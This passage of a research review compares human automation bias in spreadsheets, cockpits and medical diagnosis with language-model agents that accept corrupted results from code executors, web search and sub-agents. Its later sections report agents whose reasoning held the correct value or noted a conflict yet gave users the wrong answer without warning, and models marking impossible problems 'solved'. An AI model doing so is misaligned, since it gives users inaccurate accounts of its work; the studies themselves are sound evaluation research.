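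These percentages are only a rough guide, because real spreadsheets contain copied formulas and some errors don't affect the total. But they agree fairly well with what auditors find. Panko lists intensive inspections, most by commercial auditing firms, of 85 spreadsheets in use, and 94% of the spreadsheets contained errors.

### Following a wrong aid while the right gauge is in view

Unlike a person inspecting a spreadsheet, a pilot has several tasks at once. Automated aids take over some of them by monitoring instruments and signalling when something needs attention. These aids can cause commission errors by giving wrong advice and omission errors by failing to give an alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka also described in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

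Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

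The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3%. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and one followed none.

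(The report's discussion says that students with the aid responded to 65% of the unannounced events, but the average it gives for missed events implies 59%. The 65% may have come from the commission errors by mistake.)

These students had less excuse than the students with the rigged calculator. They knew the aid could be wrong, and on average they underestimated its accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They could also check any instruction against another part of the same screen that they knew was accurate, so a mismatch meant the aid was wrong.

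Errors did vary with students' beliefs about the aid. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more. But they answered these questions after the flights, so although distrust may have helped some students avoid errors, others may have distrusted the aid because they had caught its mistakes.

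Professional pilots made the same kinds of errors. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* (1998), pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one case, an automated warning falsely indicated an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators for confirming a fire.

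Shutting down an engine because of an uncertain fire warning is more understandable given that ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine. If it is 50 times as bad, a pilot who has to choose immediately should shut the engine down whenever the probability of a fire is above about 2%. This justifies acting on an uncertain warning, but not failing to check the other indicators first, unless checking them would have taken too long.

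In Mosier's research, experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to make omission errors. Bishop and McDaid found the opposite with spreadsheets. One difference is that their accountants were searching for errors, whereas the pilots were flying an aircraft and had years of experience with automation that worked.

### Doctors and computer-read electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a trace. Many ECG machines also print a computer's interpretation on the same page, so the doctor can check it against the trace. The doctor is in a similar position to the students with the gauges, except that reading a trace takes considerable skill.

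Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) tested residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, with ECGs that sometimes carried a wrong computer interpretation. The residents agreed with the wrong interpretation about two-thirds of the time when they saw it, but made the same error only about one-third of the time when they read the same kind of ECG without it.

A wrong computer interpretation can also affect what doctors do without affecting how they say they read the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case description and an ECG. Each resident drew a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and others had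 no interpretation.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they read the ECG. But 30% of those shown the computer's wrong interpretation recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those not shown it. Even among residents who had themselves concluded that the trace showed ischaemia, the computer's agreement raised the share recommending the procedure from 25% to 54%. They may have treated it as a second opinion and so felt sure enough to recommend an invasive procedure. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other cases, but it suggests that counting only wrong readings can miss part of the harm.

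In experiments, researchers set how often the computer is wrong, so it is useful to compare their results with ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* provides one of the few estimates of how often professionals accept errors that nobody planted. It examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had diagnosed one of these two irregular heart rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected (40%), and 12 patients received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, that they did not need. The study relied on patient records, so it would have counted a doctor who noticed an error but wrote nothing down as accepting it.

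More experienced doctors seem to change automated ECG interpretations more often, though not consistently. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) analysed 159,630 ECGs and found that doctors changed about 30% of the interpretations. The rate was 24.7% for doctors with less than 15 years of experience, 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. These figures measure how often doctors disagreed with the computer, not how often they were right, so doctors who change more interpretations may be catching more errors, changing more correct readings, or receiving more difficult cases.

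### A faulty airspeed indicator

Accidents show in detail how experts can act on a wrong instrument reading. On 6 February 1996, Birgenair Flight 301, a Boeing 757, took off at night from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic and crashed into the sea within minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had flown for more than 20,000 hours.

During the take-off run, the captain noticed that the airspeed indicator on the captain's side was not working. The first officer's indicator was working, and the captain continued the take-off. As the aircraft climbed, the captain's indicator seemed to recover and then showed a speed that was much too high.

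An airspeed indicator compares the pressure of air entering a forward-facing pitot tube with the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. The investigators concluded that something, probably an insect nest, had blocked the captain's tube. The blocked tube held air at roughly ground-level pressure. The outside pressure fell as the aircraft climbed, so the difference grew and the indicator showed a rising speed regardless of how fast the aircraft was flying. At 5,000 feet, the fall in pressure alone would produce a reading of more than 300 knots.

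The autopilot used the same faulty reading and raised the nose, engine power fell, and the aircraft slowed down. The first officer's indicator showed about 200 knots and falling, and a standby indicator was also available, but the captain concluded that both main indicators were wrong. Then an overspeed warning sounded. It came from the same blocked tube as the high reading, so it was not independent evidence, though it seemed to confirm that reading. Soon afterwards the control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was flying too slowly to stay in the air. The crew now had conflicting speed warnings, and they did not recover in time.

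This failure was more complicated than believing a wrong number, because the captain knew before leaving the ground that the indicator was faulty, and the crew noticed in the air that the readings disagreed. They did not work out in time which reading to trust, while the autopilot continued to act on the wrong one.

Training can make such conflicts harder to resolve. Panko points out that pilots learn to trust their instruments over their own perceptions when flying through cloud. This is sound advice, because people easily lose their sense of direction when they cannot see the horizon. But it means that a pilot at night can do little except compare the instruments with one another, while the aircraft is already responding to one of them.

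Even a large collection of accident reports cannot show how often experts accept a faulty reading, because investigators study the cases in which the crew failed to catch it. When a crew identifies a bad indicator and uses the other one, the plane lands safely and few people hear about the flight.

### Why experts stop looking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation and found that when people have several tasks, experts as well as novices pay less attention to whatever an automated system already handles. It proposed that they do this because they can't watch everything. This rarely causes trouble if the system is reliable, but when it does fail, they are likely to be looking at something else.

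In Skitka's experiment, students who had the aid could gain little from monitoring the gauges themselves. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so catching every such event without the aid's help would have required a look about every ten seconds, or around 400 looks over the eight flights. Students without the aid would have found 78 events this way. Students with the aid would have found only four that it had not already announced, and each look took attention away from the joystick task, so it is not surprising that they looked less.

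The same reasoning explains why experience might not help, or might even do harm. A pilot who has used a reliable system for years has had thousands of chances to learn that checking it turns up no errors, while a novice has had few. So experts may be better than novices at interpreting a gauge but less likely to look at it.

Inattention explains omission errors better than commission errors. Someone given an instruction by an aid knows where to look, and in Skitka's experiment the relevant gauge was on the same screen. Some students may have obeyed without looking, while others may have looked but given the aid more weight than the gauge. Which of these happened cannot be determined from the number of errors alone.

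The attention account is also a weak explanation for errors by people who have only one task. The students with the rigged calculator had nothing else to watch and no time limit, and most of them still accepted wrong answers. Nor does the account easily explain the results for Southern and Arnsten's residents, who read the trace about as well with the wrong interpretation as without it but were still influenced by the computer in their treatment decisions. As Alberdi and colleagues argue, omission errors can also have causes other than inattention. For example, a person might see a warning sign but misjudge it as harmless because no alert sounded.

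### Wrong advice from AI

Recent experiments test professionals with advice that comes, or seems to come, from AI. Dratsch and colleagues made the clearest comparison of experience levels, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

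| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, since all three groups did about equally well when it was right. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group, but still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. The table doesn't show how accurate the radiologists were without suggestions, so the decline from the middle column to the last may reflect help from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones. According to the review, the figures also shouldn't be applied directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

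Unlike pilots, these radiologists had no competing tasks that could explain why they followed so many wrong suggestions. However, choosing between neighbouring categories on a scale is often a matter of judgement, and a suggestion may be more persuasive when the right answer is uncertain.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in AI-assisted diagnosis, as it is with spreadsheets. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), experienced and inexperienced clinicians diagnosed autism with help from an AI system. They were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. They were somewhat more confident with the system than without it, but their confidence did not track whether the system was right.

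Doctors may keep following bad advice even after seeing its consequences. Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with a total of 223 doctors, which Khusainov (2026) described in a Russian-language report for the medical news site Medical Insider. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. For each fictional patient, an AI system indicated whether the patient was likely to respond well to the drug. The doctors then decided whether to prescribe it and learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following wrong classifications even though the outcomes contradicted them. In one experiment, they did not recognise that the drug had no effect.

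Experience may also be little help against an AI system that misleads on purpose. In a randomised experiment with 225 physicians, Barrit and colleagues found that experience gave no clear protection (*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, 2026).

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), a study of real AI errors, provides the most encouraging recent evidence. Clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw the AI system's diagnosis and could change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the system's in 395 of those (79%).

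Of the 395 switches, 379 led to the correct diagnosis. The counts also show roughly how well the clinicians distinguished good advice from bad. They accepted 16 wrong diagnoses from the system and rejected at least 33 others, because in 33 cases they turned down the system's diagnosis and ended up with the right one. So when they disagreed with the system, they accepted its diagnosis at most 33% of the time if it was wrong (16 of at least 49) and at least 84% of the time if it was right (379 of no more than 450).

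These rates leave out cases in which the clinician and the system made the same mistake, because there was no disagreement to make the clinician reconsider. Giving a diagnosis first may also have helped the clinicians resist wrong advice, which makes the result hard to compare with the mammogram experiment. Clinicians changed 46 correct first diagnoses to wrong ones, but in 33 of these cases they were not following the system, which had agreed with their correct diagnosis.

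Professors of otology, who specialise in diseases of the ear, accepted the system's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in 11 of 26 cases (42%). The senior residents did about as well, with 14 of 30 (47%), but the remaining counts imply that the junior residents were right in only 8 of 48 (17%). The junior residents rejected the system's advice slightly more often than the senior residents, but were much worse at choosing when to reject it.

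## How often do language-model agents accept wrong tool results?

Agents often accept wrong tool results, but how often depends on the model, the tool and the kind of error. Yang and colleagues corrupted the results of three tools for 14 models. On average, the models accepted 35.5% of the smaller arithmetic errors from a code executor and 68.0% of plausible falsehoods from a web search. One model accepted 4.9% of those arithmetic errors, while another accepted 60.4%.

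### A broken calculator in 2024

Sun and colleagues ran an early test with 300 computer-generated equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each equation combined three random whole numbers, up to 20 in the easy ones and up to 1,000 in the hard ones. The model saw each equation with a calculator's output. In the broken version, the output had one wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. For example, a correct answer of 25 could become 21, 205 or −25.

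| Model | Best accuracy without calculator | Accuracy with working calculator | Accuracy with broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than with none. GPT-3.5 lost 62.6 percentage points, more than the maximum of 47 given in the paper's main text. A small part of that loss may come from the prompts, because GPT-3.5's best score without a calculator came from a prompt with five worked examples. Without those examples, it scored 79.7%.

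These figures measure the harm to accuracy rather than how often models accepted the calculator's output, since a model that rejected the output and then miscalculated also got the answer wrong. But Sun and colleagues found that the models tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it.

The models were better at spotting errors when they were asked only to check the output. Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models to accept or reject each. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly, although it had solved only 22.7% of the equations with the broken calculator. The larger models rejected most of the wrong outputs, even for equations they could not solve.

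The models rejected more wrong outputs when more characters differed from the correct answer, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less. They also missed far more errors when the correct answer was above a million.

All five models are now old, and none of them actually called the calculator. Its output was simply part of the prompt.

### Wrong results from a code executor

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, published in September 2026, the agents did make the calls. The arithmetic part had 300 problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. An agent wrote a short program in the language Python, and a code executor ran it and returned the output. Whenever a program ran successfully, the experimenters replaced every number *o* in its output with a wrong number *o′*:

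*o′* = *s* × *o* × *r* or *o′* = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100.

Here *p* sets the size of the error, and *s* is either 1, which keeps the sign, or −1, which reverses it. The problems were split almost evenly between multiplying and dividing, and between keeping and reversing the sign. *p* ranged from 1 to 100 for the smaller errors and from 101 to 10,000 for the larger ones. The experimenters drew *p* on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the smaller errors had *p* below 10.

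For example, if the correct output is 52 and *p* is 15, then *r* is 1.15. Multiplying gives 59.8 and dividing gives about 45.2. With the sign reversed, the agent sees −59.8 or −45.2. The 59.8 is almost the same as the 60 that LaCour and colleagues' students saw. The other wrong answer those students saw, 114, corresponds to a *p* of about 120, so it would be among the larger errors here.

The table shows the results for seven of the 14 models and the average for all 14. The last column gives the override rate for the smaller errors, counting only problems that the model could usually solve without the tool.

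| Model | Accuracy without tool | Smaller errors accepted | Larger errors accepted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
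| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

The agents still accepted about a quarter of the larger errors, which made a result at least twice the correct value or less than half of it. Most of the 14 models tested are small models or cheaper versions of larger ones, so the averages may not apply to the most capable models.

Skill at arithmetic did little to stop agents from accepting wrong results. Muse Glimmer, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano all solved 93% to 94% of the problems without a tool, but GPT-5.4 nano accepted more than seven times as many of the smaller errors as either of the others. Agents did somewhat better on problems they could usually solve, accepting 33.5% of the wrong answers on average. The averages in the table imply a rate of roughly 47% for the other problems.

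The agents accepted 56.3% of the smaller errors that kept the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. The 35.5% in the table is an average of these two rates. For an ordinary-looking error like 60 instead of 52, 56.3% is the more relevant rate.

Agents also accepted many more errors in some operations than in others:

| Operation | Smaller errors accepted |
|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% |
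| Remainder | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% |
| Power | 48.0% |
| Logarithm | 57.1% |

One likely reason is that some results are easier to check than others. For example, a remainder has to be smaller than the divisor, but there are few simple rules like this for logarithms. GPT-OSS-120B accepted every wrong logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

The results for powers suggest that many models checked the sign and little else. All the powers in the test used positive numbers, so no correct result was negative. Seven of the 14 models accepted between 48% and 50% of the wrong powers, about the share they would have accepted by rejecting only the negative results. DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted 78%. At most 52% of the wrong powers were positive, so it must have accepted more than half of the negative ones.

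### Were the agents wrong to trust the executor?

Like a student with a reliable calculator, an agent can have good reason to accept a code executor's result over its own. GPT-5.4 nano gets 6.4% of these problems wrong without a tool. Even if one in 100 executor results were wrong, the executor would be wrong in only about 14% of its disagreements with nano. Accepting an answer that is a few percent off can therefore be sensible, even for a model that usually gets such problems right.

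This argument does not justify accepting a result with an impossible sign, because a correct executor would never return one. Nano accepted 43.8% of the smaller errors with a reversed sign, and these acceptances are the clearest mistakes of judgement in the experiment.

The instructions may also have raised the acceptance rates. Yang and colleagues' prompt told the agents to use the tool to solve the problem, and some may have treated this as an instruction to report whatever it returned.

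Models accepted wrong results less often on word problems, at a rate of 21.5% compared with 56.3% for bare expressions. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 871 word problems with large, awkward numbers, and this time none of the errors reversed the sign. Acceptance ranged from 1.7% for Gemma 4 12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It's unclear why the overall rate was so much lower, because the word problems also used different operations and were tested on only half as many models.

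### Search results and summaries

For the web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 factual questions and gave each one a plausible, an unrelated and an invented false answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the unrelated one was "11", and the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave". They then had a language model rewrite the search results to remove the correct answer and make a false one fit the surrounding text.

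The agents accepted 68.0% of the plausible answers, 36.9% of the invented ones and 12.6% of the unrelated ones. An invented name is still the right type of answer to a question about a person, so agents seem to check the type of an answer more reliably than whether it is true.

Agents accepted plausible falsehoods more often about facts that change quickly (76.6%) than about facts that never change (59.7%). Accepting a search result is often reasonable, because the answer to a question such as who holds an office may have changed since the model's knowledge cutoff. But that can't explain why agents accepted falsehoods about facts that never change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results. The override rate for facts that never change was 53.9%.

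Larger models did somewhat better, but still accepted about half of the plausible falsehoods. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the questions to four of them:

| Model | Plausible falsehoods accepted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |

The override rates are rough estimates. They are based on one attempt without the tool instead of three, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

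The third tool was a sub-agent, a second language model that summarised documents for the first. One corrupted summary described the Transformer, a language-model design built on a mechanism called attention, as using convolution instead. The agents repeated 40.1% of such false claims, and the override rate was 26.8%.

In a harder test, agents answered four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents with the help of a sub-agent's report. They chose the false answer supported by the report 94.7% of the time. This is weak evidence that agents trust reports too much, because they had no access to the documents and nothing else to go on. On questions the models had answered correctly without a report, they switched to the report's false answer 91.9% of the time. This override rate is weak evidence too, because the models were right only 40.3% of the time without a report, so some of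 those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Errors from different tools can also combine. In another test, six models had to find a fact about a book and then use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models solved more than 98% of the tasks. When the tools returned both a wrong fact and a wrong calculation, the models solved 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with a search tool.

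### The same number from a tool and from a user

Agents accepted wrong numbers far less often from the user than from a code executor. Yang and colleagues put the corrupted arithmetic results in the user's message for six of the models, without a code executor. Acceptance fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. On problems the models could solve alone, it fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 48.8% of the wrong numbers from the executor and none from the user.

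When the user supplied a correct number, the models gave the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with about 86% when they had no number, so they were not simply ignoring it. Wrong numbers from the user rarely misled them. The models could therefore reject most of these errors, but they did not do so when the errors came from the executor.

One possible explanation is that a model with an executor can hand over the calculation and never produce its own answer. Without an executor, the model has to do the calculation itself, which gives it an answer to compare with the user's number. The instructions may matter as well, since only the agents with an executor were told to use it. Yang and colleagues point out that the two conditions differed in tool access and conversation structure, so the result doesn't prove that models trust tools more than they trust people. A fairer test would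 leave the executor available and put the wrong number in the user's message.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the instructions at least partly explain whether models accept a wrong number. Their models had no tool to call and found the wrong number in the prompt, much like the models that received it from a user, but they often copied it. The prompt called the number a calculator's result and told the models to refer to it. However, Sun and colleagues' models were also much weaker at arithmetic.

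For searches and summaries, the six models accepted falsehoods from tools and users at similar rates. They accepted 75.4% of plausible falsehoods from a search tool and 77.4% of those from a user. For false claims in summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 36.7%. The difference from arithmetic may be partly because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out who holds an office. However, the models accepted most of the false search results even on questions they could answer from memory. They may have assumed that their memory was out of date, which isn't a concern with arithmetic.

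### Questioning a result and passing it on

Some agents accepted a wrong result after questioning it in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of six models in runs where the agent had accepted one of the smaller errors. Only the two Qwen models made their full reasoning available, and the results for arithmetic were striking:

| | Qwen3 30B (thinking) | Qwen3 235B (thinking) |
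|---|---|---|
| Runs with an accepted error | 355 | 173 |
| Reasoning mentioned a conflict | 312 (87.9%) | 166 (96.0%) |
| Reasoning contained the correct value | 259 (73.0%) | 111 (64.2%) |
| Final answer warned the user | 0 | 12 (6.9%) |

The second row probably overstates how often the models had serious doubts, because a language model labelled the reasoning and its definition of a conflict included remarks about rounding and formatting. The third row is harder to dismiss, because in most of these runs the correct answer appeared in the reasoning but the user received a different number.

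The agents may have treated the executor as more reliable than their own arithmetic, which can be sensible, or they may have treated the instruction to use it as binding. But neither reason justifies leaving out a warning. They could have added one sentence reporting that their own calculation gave a different value, so the user could decide which to use.

Such warnings were rare for nearly all the models. Across the search and arithmetic tests, agents warned the user in 4.2% of the answers in which they accepted a wrong result. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search answers in which it accepted a wrong result. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate across both tests was 1.5%.

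It is less clear how often the other models detected a problem, because OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano mentioned a conflict in 13.8% of the arithmetic runs in which it accepted an error, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 4.1%. The models may have detected fewer conflicts, or the summaries may have left some out.

Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were wrong than when they were right, which is another sign of doubt. Repeating the calculation could not help, because the experimenters altered the output in the same way each time, just as the rigged calculator repeated its error for students who retyped the problem. Printing a known number would have exposed the fault immediately. The experimenters multiplied every number in the output by the same factor, so a program that printed 1 would have returned something like 1.15.

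The internal activity of some models also contained information about the fault. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of three models, recorded just after each had received its first result, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the result. Given one run with a correct result and one with a wrong result, the classifier could tell which was which more than 99% of the time. This doesn't show that the models had identified the result as wrong. The wrong results included impossible signs and enormous numbers, so the classifier may have learned to recognise odd-looking numbers, and a model doesn't necessarily use all the information that a classifier can find in its activity.

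### Silent faults in longer tasks

In longer tasks, agents are much better at noticing an explicit error message than a silent fault. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials of tasks such as booking travel and managing files, with at most one fault in each. The six models came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, none of which is recent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a silent fault and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

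These figures can be corrected for false alarms. Suppose that agents raise false alarms at the same rate *a* whether or not there is a fault, and that they treat a share *h* of faulty results as problems. The share of faults that they really notice is then

(*h* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

This gives about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for silent faults. So these agents probably missed more than half of the silent faults.

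Agents detected explicit errors at almost exactly the same rate whether the error was a time-out, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, although each requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond much more to the error message than to the content of a result.

Kraishan found that reasoning models detected fewer faults, which seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results. In their arithmetic test, the version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering accepted 39.4% of the smaller errors, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary version. For Qwen3 235B, the rates were 19.2% and 37.9%. The findings may differ because Kraishan relied on what agents write after a call, and a reasoning model may handle a suspect result in its reasoning before it writes anything to the user.

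A silent fault can do more damage when later steps depend on the faulty result. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks that required chains of tool calls. Some faults affected only the first call to a tool, so the agent could fix them by trying again. The table shows how often two of the models completed the tasks with these faults.

| Model | No fault | One explicit error | One silent fault |
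|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% |

These are success rates, and an agent can fail without accepting the faulty result, for example by noticing the fault and responding badly. But agents could make a second call to remedy the fault in both kinds of trial, so the drop from the third column to the fourth comes mostly from the missing error message.

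Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from a fault, whether or not they finished the task. With a prompt that warned of possible failures, the average recovery rate was 37 points lower for silent faults than for explicit errors. Among the six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success on fault-free tasks, but only about 5 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a precise trend.

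In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents with real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs with nine types of fault, 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the agent, ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The researchers trace these answers to "silent ingestion", in which an agent takes faulty data as valid when it first sees it and then builds on it. The percentages leave out runs in which the agent accepted faulty data but did not finish with a confident wrong answer, so they don't measure how often agents accept faulty data.

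### Do newer models do better?

Some fairly recent models still accept most silent faults when they can't easily work out the answer themselves. Dip and colleagues asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the catalogue might ignore one of the conditions and return a count that was too high. Seven models with public weights reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs, with individual models ranging from 32% to 87%. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series averaged 70.2%.

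The seven models also failed to give the correct count in about 15% of runs without a fault, so some of these wrong counts were the agents' own mistakes. The agents also could not see the records, so they had less reason to doubt the result than an agent given a wrong sum. They could still have tested the catalogue with more queries. For example, if 120 records meet the first condition, the number that also meet the second and the number that don't must add up to 120.

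For even newer models, the closest evidence comes from a test with flawed problems instead of faulty tools. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In some problems, the stated load would collapse the beam or the stated speed would burst the disk, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist. The models had to mark each answer "solved" or "cannot solve".

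Several models calculated the load limits almost exactly but accepted problems with loads that exceeded them. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams, Claude Opus 5 rejected one, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two, though a few of Gemini's misses were calls that produced no answer. All three solved at least 19 of the 20 possible beams. When Yang and Wang asked only for the limit, the models' typical error was at most 0.014%, yet some of the loads the models accepted were 10% to 30% too high.

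As in the arithmetic test, some replies contained evidence that their own answer was wrong. In one problem, where the load was about 30% above the collapse limit, Claude Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the limit but still gave a value for the impossible quantity and marked the problem as solved. Yang and Wang classified 74 replies in which the three models accepted an impossible problem. Of these, 27, all from the two Claude models, either stated that the limit had been exceeded or printed a limit below the given load or speed.

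The problems were partly at fault because the original text did not say which of two beam sections determines the strength at the middle support. Most of the impossible beams become possible if one assumes the stronger section. But when Yang and Wang stated the rule, Claude Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams, even though it said in 13 of those replies that the load was not feasible.

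The models could judge the problems correctly when that was their only task. Yang and Wang wrote new problems and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible cases and no possible ones. When it had to give full answers to the same problems, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible cases. Two years earlier, Sun and colleagues had similarly found that their models were better at judging a calculator's output than at answering correctly when that output was wrong.

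Yang and Wang let Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 run Python programs, but neither model's rejection rate changed detectably. With Python, Claude Opus 5 accepted 28 impossible problems. In 22 of them, its own program had correctly printed a limit below the stated load or speed, which showed that the problem was impossible, but the model still reported it as solved.

Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 20 impossible beams and all 18 impossible disks, with no false alarms. Gemini 4 Argon, also new, rejected only three of the beams and returned no answer for 15. The perfect scores are encouraging, but rejecting an impossible problem is different from rejecting a wrong tool result. A model can check an impossible load in the question itself, whereas a wrong result comes from a source the model has good reason to trust. Yang and colleagues,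 Zhu and colleagues, Kraishan, and Dip and colleagues all ran their faulty-tool experiments on models older than the three with perfect scores.

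## Do agents accept wrong results more or less often than people?

On average, the agents in the largest test accepted wrong arithmetic less often than students using a rigged calculator did, but some models accepted it about as often. When the error was fairly small and the answer had the right sign, 79% to 93% of the students showed no suspicion. Individual models accepted between 7% and 88% of such errors. The two tests differ in many ways, so any ranking based on them is tentative.

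A short search found no study that gave people and agents the same faulty tool on the same problems, though one may exist. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies concepts from research on automation bias to a language model that uses a code-analysis tool. Shared concepts make research on people and agents easier to compare, but a direct comparison also requires testing both on the same faults.

### The closest pair of tests

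The best available comparison is between the calculator studies by LaCour and colleagues and the code-executor test by Yang and colleagues. In both, an arithmetic tool returned wrong numbers in the usual format and repeated the error if the user tried again. The student figures in the table come from the studies that offered no prize.

| Fault | Students who showed no suspicion | Wrong results that agents accepted |
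|---|---|---|
| Smaller error | 79% (subtraction) and 93% (division), with 15% added | 35.5%, with errors of 1–100% |
| Smaller error, right sign only | Same as above | 56.3% |
| Smaller error, right sign, on problems the user can solve alone | Unknown | 50.9% |
| Larger error | 39% (subtraction) and 85% (division), with 120% added | 24.5%, with errors of 101–10,000% |
| Reversed sign | 42% (−9 × −7) | 14.7%, with errors of 1–100% as well |

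The students' 60 and 648 had the right sign, so 56.3% is the fairer figure to set beside them.

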